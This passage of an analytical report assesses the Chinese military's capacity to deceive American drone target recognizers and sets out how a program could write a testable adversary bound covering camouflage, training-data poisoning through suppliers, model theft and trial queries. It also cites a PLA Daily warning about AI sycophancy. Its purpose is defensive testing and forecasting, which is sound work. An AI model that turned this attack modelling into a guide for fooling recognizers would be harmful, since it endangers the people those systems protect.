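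Research papers are most useful for estimating the knowledge and methods in the bound, for which they set a minimum. If Chinese military scientists have published a technique, a tester should assume that the PLA can use it. Since much of this research is international, the same assumption is reasonable for other capable states, and a Chinese paper that repeats a foreign experiment may add no evidence about China in particular. Papers can also make attacks look easier than they are, because researchers often have direct access to the target model. They cannot show whether an opponent has the same access to the model inside an American drone.

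Chinese specialists also write about their own military's weaknesses. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, defense industry engineers or researchers wrote 16, and academics outside the PLA's universities wrote 12. The writers worried about the PLA's data collection and management, advanced sensors, network security, and standards and testing. Many also doubted that AI was trustworthy enough for military use.

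Bresnick's findings cast doubt on Chinese AI and bear on counter-AI only indirectly. A Chinese unit designing a pattern to make an American recognizer miss a tank would need images like those the American sensor takes, a substitute model to practice on, and a rigorous trial to check the result. Poor data, sensors and testing would hamper every step. They would matter much less to a unit that puts out inflatable tanks or floods the area with radio noise. The findings are therefore a reason to lower estimates of China's most sophisticated attacks, but they give little reason to expect fewer crude ones.

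The articles may also misrepresent the PLA's condition. Bresnick cautions that even authors within the PLA may not know about its latest work, and that they may withhold criticism because it can damage their careers. He therefore treated recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness, although some may have been ordinary advice. He thinks deliberate deception is unlikely, since the authors were writing mainly for other Chinese specialists.

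The articles are about four years old or more, and the later procurement requests show that the PLA was trying to improve its data and sensors. But the official press still admits to problems. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* describes a *PLA Daily* article on AI models that bend the facts to suit their users. Such an admission is easier to believe than a claim of success because the newspaper has little to gain from it.

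### Exercises and training

The most detailed public account of Chinese forces deceiving a machine comes from an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. According to Singer and Graham, the Blue Force fired on what it took to be the Red Force's artillery and appeared to destroy it. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the exercise controllers called a halt and announced that Blue had already lost more than half its fire units. The Red commander had set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had directed its fire at the decoys, and firing had revealed its own guns' positions.

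The exercise shows that PLA commanders can combine physical decoys with false signals and use the enemy's mistake to find their next target. How much of the success came from fooling the AI is unclear, because human gunners might have fallen for the same decoys. To separate the two effects, the controllers would have had to rerun the trial with the same decoys but no AI-assisted targeting, and the published account mentions no such comparison. The Blue Force was also Chinese and presumably used Chinese equipment, which the Red commander may have known well, so his success is weak evidence of how the decoys would work against an American model he had never seen. The army may also have chosen to publicize the exercise because it made a good lesson.

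Other training prepares Chinese troops to see through deception. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets in its drills, so pilots had to tell them apart. Air-defense units train against very low-flying aircraft, and related Chinese studies treat this as a contest between decoys and recognition software. In April 2025, *PLA Daily* warned commanders against relying too heavily on technology. It recommended adding deception to simulations and holding war games in which officers practice spotting and overruling bad advice from a machine.

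Soldiers who train against decoys learn which ones are convincing, so an analyst may infer that they also have some skill in using them. Exercises can help to set the methods and resources in the bound, particularly how an opponent combines several cheap measures, but they are much weaker evidence of what the opponent knows. A drone program that based its bound on the exercises at Zhurihe could reasonably assume that the PLA would use dummy vehicles with false signatures, but it would need other evidence to assume that the PLA can tailor them to the drone's own AI model.

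### Decoys and disguises in the war in Ukraine

Analysts have less reason to suspect staged results in the war between Russia and Ukraine, where each side is trying to deceive a real enemy. Satellite photographs from 2023 showed car tires spread over the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at Engels air base. Some observers guessed that the tires would protect the aircraft from small drones carrying explosives. In 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognizing a plane with, for example, tires on its wings. She did not give a measured effect, such as how often a missile's seeker recognized the same bomber with and without tires.

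Ukraine has used decoys too. In 2022, Ukrainian officials told the *Washington Post* that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The count is a rough measure of how well the decoys worked, and it came from the side that benefited from the story. Russian drone operators had found the copies and passed on their positions, so the strikes are evidence that the decoys fooled people, but they do not show whether the decoys would have fooled a recognition model.

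Neither case provides a failure rate that a tester could apply to another system. An analyst can still infer that an opponent may try to deceive machine vision with nearly free materials that need no laboratory. A bound for an American drone that allows only for computed patterns would exclude materials such as the tires.

China's military is studying the war in Ukraine, but US accounts differ on what it has learned. Singer and Graham argue that the PLA's counter-AI work reflects lessons from a battlefield saturated with sensors, where deception has become more important. In the Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the passage on the subject mentions Chinese interest in autonomous platforms, satellite communications, urban fighting and control of the public narrative, but not deception of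 machine vision. Analysts should therefore be careful about assuming the PLA has adopted every Russian or Ukrainian trick.

### What US intelligence says in public

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes an annual assessment of threats to the United States. The latest came out on March 18, 2026, and according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), it reflects the views of the entire intelligence community. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares it with the two previous editions. The 2026 edition gives AI much more prominence, names China as the most capable competitor, and notes that AI has influenced targeting in recent conflicts. It also warns that autonomous weapons need careful engineering before wide deployment. The 2025 edition drew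 attention to Russia's battlefield use of AI, especially against drones, but using AI to stop a weapon is different from defeating an opponent's AI. The comparison mentions no statement about counter-AI in any of the three editions.

The executive summary of the Pentagon's December 2025 report on China lists military AI, biotechnology and hypersonic missiles among the technologies that China is developing faster, but it does not mention attacks on an opponent's AI. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) highlights the report's finding that China has been catching up in generative AI, which includes large language models (LLMs). According to Andrew Erickson's *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025), this edition concentrates on new developments and leaves out much of the background given in earlier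 ones. A subject could therefore be missing because the Pentagon's view of it had not changed.

The significance of an omission depends on how likely the agencies were to mention the subject. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China can reliably fool American recognizers. The analyst also believes that the agencies would reveal such a capability in a public report one time in five, and would never report one that did not exist. If a report does not mention the capability, the analyst's estimate should drop only to 44 percent. If the agencies would reveal it nine times in ten, the same omission would cut the estimate to 9 percent. The figures are invented, but the first case is probably closer to reality, because a public description of how to fool American recognizers would help anyone who wanted to do it.

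NDU Press (2026), part of the US National Defense University, published an article in September describing an accelerating competition to "degrade and defeat adversary analytics". Analytics here means the software that armies use to make sense of data, including AI. An analyst could cite the article to justify asking the intelligence agencies about counter-AI, but would need their classified reporting to judge what a particular country can do.

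The public studies of China also provide less independent confirmation than their number suggests. RAND (2026), an American research organization, examined how the PLA uses AI through the army's own publications and statements. Dahm relied on the Chinese military press, and much of Singer and Graham's account comes from it too. If these studies agree, their agreement may reflect the same Chinese claims. An analyst who counted each study as separate evidence would become more confident without learning anything new about what the PLA can do.

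## Estimating how wrong the forecast can be

An analyst with excellent evidence about what the PLA can do in 2026 would still have to forecast what it could do in 2042, ten years after the drone in the earlier example reaches its first units. A program that takes its adversary bound from that forecast needs some idea of how wrong the forecast could be. Researchers have scored large sets of intelligence forecasts against events, and historians can now compare declassified American estimates of Soviet weapons with the forces the Soviet Union built.

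### Forecasts that researchers have scored

Most accuracy scores for intelligence forecasts come from Canada, and they are good. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined reports on the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. In the internal versions, the analysts had attached a probability to each firm prediction, such as one in ten for an event they thought very unlikely. Two outside experts then determined what had happened. After the researchers set aside predictions with unclear outcomes and a few others, 1,514 remained. In 94 percent of them, the analysts had given a probability above 50 percent to an event that happened or below 50 percent to one that didn't.

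The researchers also calculated a Brier score, which takes the size of each error into account:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *f* is the probability the analyst gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who gave the overall rate of the events as every forecast would have scored 0.240. The Canadians scored 0.074. Their main error was underconfidence. The correction that best fitted their record changed a 75 percent forecast to 90 percent.

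A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, looked at 3,622 forecasts and scored the 2,013 whose wording, such as "likely", the researchers could convert into numbers. It again found that the analysts were very accurate but had too little confidence, and it found no support for the idea that they did well mainly because their topics were easy. Mandel and Irwin (2021) reviewed about a decade of this research in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* and warned that accuracy falls substantially if readers supply their own meanings for words like "likely". An engineer who takes "likely" to mean 55 percent and a tester who takes it to mean 85 percent would prepare for different opponents, even if they used the same threat report.

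These results are less useful to a weapons program than the scores suggest. Mandel and Barnes divided the forecasts into those that would resolve within six months and those that would take up to about a year. Accuracy did not differ between the two groups, which is mildly reassuring, but both periods are far shorter than the 16 years between 2026 and 2042. The forecasts were also about geopolitics, such as whether either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war in the next six months.

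The researchers left out forecasts with unclear outcomes, about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, but this made little difference. The Brier score only rose to 0.090 when they gave those forecasts partial marks. A more serious gap for this purpose is that they did not score conditional forecasts, of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely", which made up 15 percent of all the judgments in the reports. Some of the most important predictions about counter-AI take this form, such as "if the opponent captures a drone, it will be able to copy the recognizer's model".

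American reports are harder to score, because the reader has to guess what probability the wording implies. One comparison of US intelligence reports with an internal prediction market, where staff bet on future events, relied on readers to estimate these probabilities. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on that comparison, found that the readers' estimates correlated strongly with their own opinions about the events, so the reports' scores may partly reflect those opinions.

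Almost nothing comparable exists for long-range forecasts. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, an article from the American grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, points out that a proper experiment takes at least ten years to produce a result. Its author instead looked for reviews of old forecasts and commissioned a new one, but found the results hard to learn from, partly because the forecasts were vaguely worded. One prediction quoted in the article, from 1975, was that by 2000 a system of relay satellites would handle data "at gigabit rates". A judge would have to decide whether one brief transmission at that speed was enough. A threat report's prediction that an opponent "will be able to degrade machine vision" by 2042 would be hard to judge for the same reason.

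### Soviet missiles

Forecasts of foreign weapons are more like a VOLT report, and the American record of forecasts about Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) is unusually complete. The figures below come from Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the National Intelligence Estimates, the joint judgments of the US intelligence agencies.

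| Date of estimate | Forecast for | ICBM launchers forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1961 | up to 500 | 4 |
| October 1963 | 1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

The 1957 estimate was part of the "missile gap", a fear that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States. Between 1954 and early 1957, analysts expected the first Soviet ICBMs to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth. After the Soviet Union tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, they revised the forecast to 1958 or 1959, which was less accurate despite the newer evidence. Garthoff blames a lack of information combined with a habit of assuming the worst, which the agencies thought prudent. Satellite photographs in 1961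 showed that the Soviets had deployed only a handful of ICBMs.

In the mid-1960s the forecasts were too low. Analysts now knew how many missiles the Soviets had, and their short-range forecasts were accurate. But they assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and the Soviets kept building. Disagreement among the agencies didn't produce a high enough estimate either. US Air Force intelligence had been much too high during the missile gap and usually gave the highest figures, yet it forecast only 600 to 900 missiles for mid-1970. A program manager who used the highest estimate available would still have planned for too few missiles.

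Analysts could have lowered their risk of being wrong by giving a wider range, but the forecast might have been less useful. In 1970 they offered three possible Soviet forces, ranging from 1,350 to 2,100 missiles. The eventual number, 1,601, fell within that range, but Garthoff calls the range too broad to be of much use.

### When new weapons arrived

Initial operational capability (IOC) dates matter as much as numbers to a program that tests against a threat ten years ahead. *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces*, a 1989 CIA evaluation, covers 17 weapon systems that intelligence analysts had expected to become operational since 1970. Ten arrived later than forecast, six on time, and one early. The evaluation gives three reasons why forecast dates were too early: analysts misread what the Soviet military needed, arms-control limits slowed some programs, and others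 ran into serious and expensive technical trouble.

Analysts also overestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would replace old weapons with new ones. In 1975 they predicted that it would replace more than 90 percent of its long-range missiles and bombers within ten years, but it replaced fewer than 60 percent. Analysts made the same kind of error in every estimate from 1974 to 1986. Each estimate included projections for high, moderate and low Soviet effort. Even the low projections were too high, because analysts varied the level of effort but kept the same mistaken assumption about the pace of replacement.

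A forecast can also be right by accident. Estimates in the mid-1970s correctly bracketed the number of Soviet nuclear warheads, but only because two errors cancelled out, so anyone who checked only the total would have trusted the method. Analysts expected about half as many warheads on each new submarine missile as the Soviets installed, and expected the new missiles to arrive much faster than they did.

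Another review declassified by the CIA, covering the estimates of 1966 to 1975, shows that analysts mostly identified the improvements the Soviets would seek, but not exactly when or in what form they would appear. For example, analysts expected more accurate missiles with several separately aimed warheads, but nobody anticipated that Soviet engineers would fit much larger missiles into silos of the same diameter.

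This record gives only a rough idea of how large the errors can be. It covers nuclear forces, where a few leaders decided the totals and treaties later capped them. Historians also tend to dwell on famous mistakes, and Garthoff judges the CIA's overall record to be good. In forecasts made five to ten years ahead with the help of satellites, even analysts' highest estimates were 18 to 49 percent below the number the Soviets deployed. Without satellites, analysts were wrong by a factor of more than a hundred over three and a half years.

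### Why counter-AI may be harder to forecast

In 1981 CIA analysts claimed to have identified about 85 percent of the new weapon systems that the Soviet Union would probably introduce that decade. The claim was itself a forecast, but the reasoning was sensible because a modern weapon took ten years or more to develop and test, so any that would matter by 1990 were already under way and probably visible.

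Skeptics can argue that counter-AI has no such pipeline, since it needs no large test range or factory and an opponent can change methods in weeks. Much of the relevant research is public, and an attack's strength depends on how much the opponent knows about the American model. Each point is at least partly true, but they do not all support the same conclusion.

Most counter-AI work involves no factory, launch site or test flight that analysts could observe. American analysts could photograph Soviet launch sites and track test flights, and by 1961 they had recognized that a long pause in testing in 1958 and 1959 meant technical trouble. But the photographs mostly showed the present, not what Soviet leaders would decide later, so the estimates of the mid-1960s were right about the forces of the time and wrong about the next decade. The lack of visible evidence therefore matters less for a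 16-year forecast than it first appears to. It matters much more to anyone who needs to know whether the opponent already has the capability.

Attacks on a recognizer can change faster than missiles can. At the pace that PLA buyers often set for AI projects, an opponent could produce 20 to 40 versions of an attack in ten years. Nobody can forecast the fortieth version, but an analyst could still reasonably forecast that the opponent will be able to revise its patterns several times a year, which may be more useful to a tester. The American side can also retrain the recognizer, so the outcome in 2042 will depend partly on which side updates faster.

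Public research makes it easier to forecast which attack methods an adversary could use. Missile designers keep their work secret, but machine-learning researchers publish theirs, so an analyst can read the same papers as a Chinese engineer. A list of the methods published by 2016 would have included the ones that fooled commercial AI systems in 2026. However, open publication makes it harder to predict which countries will have a method, because any of them might. It also doesn't reveal methods that a military laboratory has kept secret.

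The dependence on what the opponent knows is the most troublesome point. Let *k* be the chance that the opponent obtains the drone's model by 2042, *a* the chance that it can then fool the recognizer reliably, and *b* the chance that it can do so without the model. The overall chance *P* is

$$P = k\,a + (1-k)\,b$$

If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.2, the overall chance is 41 percent when *k* is 0.3 and 76 percent when *k* is 0.8. These figures are invented, but they show how much the overall chance can depend on *k*. The value of *k* depends on how well American contractors guard the model and how many drones come down in enemy territory. It has little to do with foreign engineering, so an analyst who follows foreign laboratories is badly placed to estimate it.

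A tester can avoid the problem by following Kerckhoffs' principle and setting *k* to 1, so that the forecast only has to cover what an informed opponent could do. But whatever the tester assumes about secrecy, nobody in 2026 can say which inputs will fool the model that the drone will carry in 2042, because that model hasn't been trained yet.

Garthoff describes a similar oversight in the Cold War estimates. Analysts treated the Soviet threat as a fixed thing to be discovered, and rarely considered that Soviet programs might respond to American ones. The response in missiles took years and had to go through budgets and factories. Counter-AI depends much more directly on the American system it targets, since the design of the American recognizer determines which attacks succeed.

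### What an opponent still has to do

The case for predictability starts with the work needed to turn a camouflage pattern on a computer into protection in the field. To hide a tank battalion from American drones, an army has to choose a pattern, print it on material in the right colors, deliver it, and teach crews to keep it clean and correctly fitted. These steps take time, and some leave evidence in contracts, deliveries and exercises. The Soviet record suggests that they may also run late. If technical trouble delayed top-priority missiles, it could well delay camouflage that has to work against a sensor its makers have never had in their possession.

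This argument works well for tailored physical attacks but poorly for other kinds. The tires Russia laid on its bombers needed no production line, and an air force could copy the idea within days. Attacks on training data or on the drone's computers require no equipment that an army must issue to its troops. An analyst who counted on a long period of manufacture and training would probably miss both the crudest attacks and the purely digital ones.

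Physics is a firmer basis for a forecast. A thermal camera responds to infrared radiation, so an opponent who wants to deceive it has to hide a vehicle's heat, change how the heat appears, or produce the same heat somewhere else. That will still be true in 2042. The program office knows which sensors its drone carries, so analysts can work through the ways to alter the signal each one receives and ask which materials the opponent has or could buy. If the drone compared a thermal image with an ordinary photograph, the opponent would have to deceive both sensors at once.

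But physics limits only what reaches the recognizer, not how the recognizer interprets it. For example, the larger printed patches that overcame a published defense required no new materials. Analysts can therefore use a forecast based on sensors to predict a good deal about the means of deception but rather little about the success rate. Such a forecast also does not cover attacks that bypass the sensors, such as tampering with a supplier's copy of the model.

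The remaining argument is that opponents publish their doctrine. Chinese military writers do describe the kinds of attack they favor, but the Cold War record suggests that such writing is of limited help to a forecaster. In 1961 American analysts had much better material than newspaper articles, because Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA, had supplied secret and top secret editions of the Soviet General Staff's journal, *Military Thought*. According to Garthoff, the analysts used them for an estimate that November and learned a lot about how Soviet officers thought a nuclear war would go. Yet the estimate projected a Soviet ICBM force of "several hundred" for 1964 to 1967 and implied that this would be enough for Soviet purposes. By mid-1967 the Soviet Union had nearly 700 launchers, and the number was rising fast.

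How well analysts can predict counter-AI therefore depends on what the forecast has to specify. Cold War analysts usually predicted the direction of improvement correctly, and a forecast that China in 2042 will have inflatable vehicles with false heat signatures, and engineers who can revise a camouflage pattern within months, is of that kind. Predicting how many units will have the equipment is closer to predicting the number of Soviet missiles. No record supports a forecast that a given pattern will defeat a given recognizer in 40 percent of encounters, and a threat report that included one would be falsely precise.

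### Ten years at the pace of AI

The rate of progress in AI adds to the uncertainty. A ten-year forecast written in 2016 came a year before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Even a careful, well-sourced forecast could have missed the development that most changed the field.

Extrapolating a trend doesn't solve the problem. Researchers often express progress as a doubling time, for example the number of months in which the length of computer-intrusion task that an AI system can finish on its own doubles. If the doubling time is *d* months, ten years of steady progress would multiply that length by

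$$G = 2^{120/d}$$

*G* is about a million with a doubling time of six months and about 33,000 with eight. A two-month disagreement about the current doubling time therefore becomes a factor of 32 by the end of the forecast, even if the trend lasts. The CIA's evaluation describes a trend that did not last. Analysts used the rapid Soviet missile buildup of the late 1960s as their guide to later deployment, but the Soviet Union never came near that rate again.

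A measure of this kind would also apply to only part of the bound, because it covers cyber work, such as finding a flaw in a network and using it to get in, but not attacks on a weapon's sensors. Faster progress in cyber work would make it easier for an opponent to steal the drone's model, which would raise *k* in the earlier calculation. AI systems that write software might also shorten the time needed to design a pattern, but they would do much less to speed up printing ten thousand nets or training the crews who use them. An analyst who applied a single growth rate to all of counter-AI would probably overstate the physical attacks and could easily understate the digital ones.

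### Putting the error into the estimate

The CIA's evaluation recommended that analysts score their projections against outcomes every year and compare the newest projection with all those of the previous ten years. A service intelligence center could do the same today. Comparing a projection only with last year's can hide a steady drift, because each adjustment looks small. In the mid-1960s, analysts raised their missile forecasts a little at a time, and the forecasts remained too low for years.

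The evaluation also proposed that "low" and "high" forecasts should describe particular political, economic or military developments instead of degrees of effort. For the drone, a low case might assume that the opponent never obtains the model, and a high case that it recovers an intact drone in 2034. Readers can judge how plausible each event is, and it will be clear if one of them happens. The Department of the Air Force already allows for this approach. It wants analysts to use future threat scenarios and focus on opponents' research and emerging technologies, so that programs can adjust before a foreign capability reaches a CIP. However, its instruction does not require the centers to score their old forecasts.

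The Air Force is typical in this respect. Mandel and Irwin report that most intelligence organizations do not track their accuracy and so do not know in which direction they tend to err. They recommend scoring forecasts and stating probabilities as numbers. A center cannot assume from the Canadian results that its own analysts are also too cautious. Mandel and Barnes explicitly advise other organizations not to make their forecasts bolder without first studying their own records.

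A forecast for 2042 can't be scored in time to help the people building the drone. Analysts could attach short-range questions to it whose answers anyone can check, such as whether, before the end of 2027, the PLA will publish a request for camouflage designed to defeat machine vision, or whether an exercise report will describe decoys that also deceive thermal cameras. Correct predictions on these questions would not prove the forecast for 2042, but repeated wrong ones would be a good reason to doubt it. A center that began asking such questions in 2026 would have about five years of scores by 2031, when the testers choose their opponent.

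## Writing the adversary bound for a machine-learning component

Suppose the drone's threat report contains this sentence: "By 2042 the opponent will probably be able to degrade machine recognition of its armored vehicles." Analysts tend to get this kind of forecast right because it predicts a direction and gives no figures, but that also makes it too vague to test against. The tester needs to know what counts as degrading recognition, how much of a vehicle the opponent may cover, and whether the opponent has a copy of the model. Someone on the program has to turn the forecast into an adversary bound precise enough that two test teams working separately would build much the same attacker.

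Programs find this kind of translation difficult even when no adversary is involved. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems warns that requirements for autonomous behavior are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent, untestable or poorly defined.

### The standard in Directive 3000.09

For weapons, the writer of a bound can start from an official standard. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has chosen.

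The word "adaptive" rules out a test that uses only a fixed set of camouflage patterns, because a real opponent would redesign them after seeing the defense. "Realistic" and "practicable" rule out an unlimited attacker who always wins. Intelligence analysts have to judge whether a countermeasure is practicable for a particular army in 2042, so the writer has to return to the threat report to apply the standard. The phrase does not specify a budget, number of attempts or period of time.

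Other parts of the directive make robustness depend on the program's written requirements. Its testing rules, which the 2025 guidebook reproduces, require testers to verify that a system's AI is robust "according to design requirements". If the requirements for a recognizer don't include an attacker, a tester could satisfy that clause without staging an attack. The directive also makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI parts of these weapons. For the AI, the under secretary works with the chief AI officer on testable requirements that implement the Department's ethical principles and its Responsible AI strategy. The services must follow the same strategy when they design AI to resist adversarial attacks and spoofing (false signals).

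Program offices don't always carry that guidance into their requirements. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an article from the Arizona public radio station KJZZ, describes a survey of ten officials by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress. Each official worked on a different military AI project, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Department's Responsible AI tenets. The ten projects are among more than 300, and some were at an early stage, so the survey can't show how many programs leave an attacker out of their requirements.

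A recognizer can also fall outside the directive, which does not apply to unarmed platforms. A drone that photographs tanks and reports their positions is exempt, even if an artillery unit fires at those positions. The same drone would be covered if it carried a missile. The guidebook recommends following the directive's testing principles for every autonomous system, but a recommendation gives a tester less leverage than a requirement would with a program manager who is short of time.

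A written bound also helps to determine the scope of official approval for the weapons that need it. Most autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as certain operator-supervised defenses of bases and ships. A modified version needs new approval if the enemy countermeasures the program expects have changed enough to fall outside what the officials approved. Checking this requires a record of the countermeasures the program originally expected.

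The directive's wording may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, gave the Secretary 90 days to update the directive and called for a review every year after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) suggested that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. The 90 days ended on September 3, but the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, relaying a *Washington Post* report on United Nations talks in Geneva in early September, described the Pentagon's review as still under way.

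At those talks, a draft of international rules required autonomous weapons to work predictably and safely until the United States and Russia had that requirement removed. This is weak evidence about the next version of the directive, since a government may reject an international obligation that it is willing to impose on itself. But it gives programs a reason to write their bounds in numbers, because a limit of 90 days or 30 percent of a vehicle's surface would keep its meaning if the Department rewrote the phrase about adaptive adversaries.

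### The fields of a bound

The directive's definition of "failure" provides a partial checklist. Its listed causes include cyber attacks, supply chain infiltration, jamming, spoofing and decoys, according to the advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2023). The list ends with "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", so a weapon defeated by an attack nobody foresaw has failed under the directive even if it met its specification.

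The table shows how a program might write a bound for the drone's vehicle recognizer. All the entries are invented.

| Field | What a threat report might say | What a tester could use |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "degrade recognition" | the recognizer reports no tank at any point in a 20-frame pass at 3 km |
| Knowledge of the model | "some familiarity with US systems" | design, training method and weights of the version in service |
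| Data and supply chain | "may compromise suppliers" | can alter 0.5% of the training images, through one outside supplier; cannot alter the finished model |
| Trial queries | "able to test its methods" | unlimited runs on a copy of the model; 50 passes by a captured drone |
| Physical means | "tailored camouflage" | alters up to 30% of the area the drone can see, using printed material |
| Time to adapt | "rapid adaptation" | 90 days after each new version enters service |

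Besides hiding a tank, an opponent might want the drone to mistake a dummy for a tank and waste a missile on it, or to mistake a bus full of civilians for a troop carrier, in the hope that the strike would turn opinion against the United States. Directive 3000.09's design rules are mainly meant to prevent unintended engagements like the bus strike, which a bound that lists only hiding would leave out. Each goal needs its own failure rate, because a defense against one may do nothing against another.

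The goal also has to specify what testers count. A pattern that fools the recognizer in 80 percent of single frames would hide the tank through an entire 20-frame pass only about 1 percent of the time (0.8²⁰) if each frame were an independent trial. But the frames are not independent, because the same pattern appears on the same tank from nearly the same angle, so the true figure could be far higher. A contractor who reported results by frame and a tester who counted passes could reach very different conclusions from the same flights.

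The safest assumption is that the opponent knows everything about the model, in line with Kerckhoffs' principle. But the bound still has to identify which version the opponent knows. The Department of Defense's 2024 test manual notes that training on the same data several times can produce different models, and it tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a model to fit the hardware. An attack designed for the laboratory version may therefore work less well on the version deployed on the drone, and a test that used it would overstate the drone's robustness. A program that wants to assume less than full knowledge should at least cite evidence. The department's 2020 instruction on acquisition intelligence requires one suitable document, an analysis of what an opponent could learn by taking the system apart.

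The same instruction requires a program's protection plan to include intelligence reports on the suppliers of critical components. These reports could help fill in the supply-chain field if the program treats its data as a component. For a recognizer, the important suppliers may be the firm that labels the images and whoever trained the general-purpose model that the developers adapted. If the attacker can alter at most 0.5 percent of 200,000 training images, the limit is 1,000 images. The limit also affects how much work the test takes, because the team has to corrupt some of the data and train another copy of the model to measure the effect.

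The usefulness of a limit on trial queries depends on what the opponent already knows. An opponent who has the weights can run the model on its own computers as often as it likes, so there is no point in counting those queries. An opponent with a captured drone can run fewer trials, because the drone's sensors can break and its operators need real vehicles to film. The number of attempts matters because each one raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each new pattern had a 1 percent chance of defeating the recognizer, independently of the others, an opponent who tried 10 patterns would have about a 10 percent chance of finding one that worked, and one who tried 100 would have about a 63 percent chance.

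Physical means need the most careful wording. A tank modeled as a box 7 meters long, 3.5 meters wide and 2.4 meters high has about 75 square meters of surface, excluding the underside, and the roof accounts for 25 of them. A limit of "one third of the vehicle's surface" would let the opponent cover everything that a camera directly overhead can see. The limit should instead refer to the area visible from the drone at a stated height and angle. It should also say which sensors the material may deceive and what else crews may use, such as the tires that Russian airmen laid on their bombers.

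The opponent's time to adapt is meaningful only when compared with the program's release schedule. If the opponent needs 90 days to design a new pattern and the Department releases a new model once a year, the drone faces a tailored pattern for about 275 days a year, or three-quarters of the time. If the Department releases one every six months, the share falls to about half. The directive requires tests to confirm that developers can "rapidly" reprogram the algorithms on new data. Under a 90-day bound, testers can measure "rapidly" against those 90 days.

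An attack falls within the bound only if it stays within the limit in every field, so the bound is no more likely to hold than its least certain limit. Suppose the program assumes full knowledge, which no opponent can exceed, and analysts think each of the other five limits has a 90 percent chance of holding until 2042. If the five were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. They are probably linked, since a state rich enough to corrupt a supplier can also afford good materials. That would raise the figure, but not above 90 percent.

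### A critical intelligence parameter for a recognizer

The bound tells testers what to try before the drone enters service. The critical intelligence parameter (CIP) tells analysts what to watch for afterwards. For a physical system, engineers can often calculate the CIP. If a radar is looking for aircraft, and other conditions stay the same, the greatest range *R* at which it can detect one depends on the aircraft's radar cross-section *σ*:

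$$R = k\,\sigma^{1/4}$$

Here *k* covers the radar's power, antenna and other characteristics. Suppose the radar can detect an aircraft with a cross-section of 1 square meter at 400 kilometers, and its crew needs at least 200 kilometers of warning. The range falls to 200 kilometers when *σ* is (200/400)⁴, or about 0.06 square meters. The program can write its CIP as "an opponent fields an aircraft with a frontal cross-section below 0.06 square meters in this radar's frequency band". Analysts who know the aircraft's shape and materials can estimate its cross-section without access to the American radar.

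No such formula connects a camouflage net to the failure of a recognizer. A program might start with this:

*The opponent has issued to at least one battalion a covering that makes the recognizer miss more than 10 percent of its tanks, in daylight, at 3 kilometers.*

This sample (also invented) includes a number, a distance and a quantity of equipment, as the Air Force wants. But the 10 percent depends on both the covering and the particular American model it is used against, so an analyst who had photographed every tank in the battalion still could not say whether the opponent had reached the threshold. To find out, the intelligence center would need the model, a copy of the drone's camera and a piece of the covering, or a good imitation of one.

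The answer also changes whenever the program retrains the model. A covering that passed the threshold in February might fall below it after a March release, even though the opponent has done nothing. Armor is simpler. If engineers improve the missile, the CIP has to rise, but the foreign tank's armor is as thick as before, so analysts can compare it with the new figure at once.

A more usable version would refer only to things that analysts can observe:

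*The opponent has (a) obtained an intact drone or a copy of a model still in service; or (b) issued to at least one battalion coverings that alter more than 30 percent of the area visible from above, in both visible light and infrared; or (c) changed such coverings within 90 days of a new American release.*

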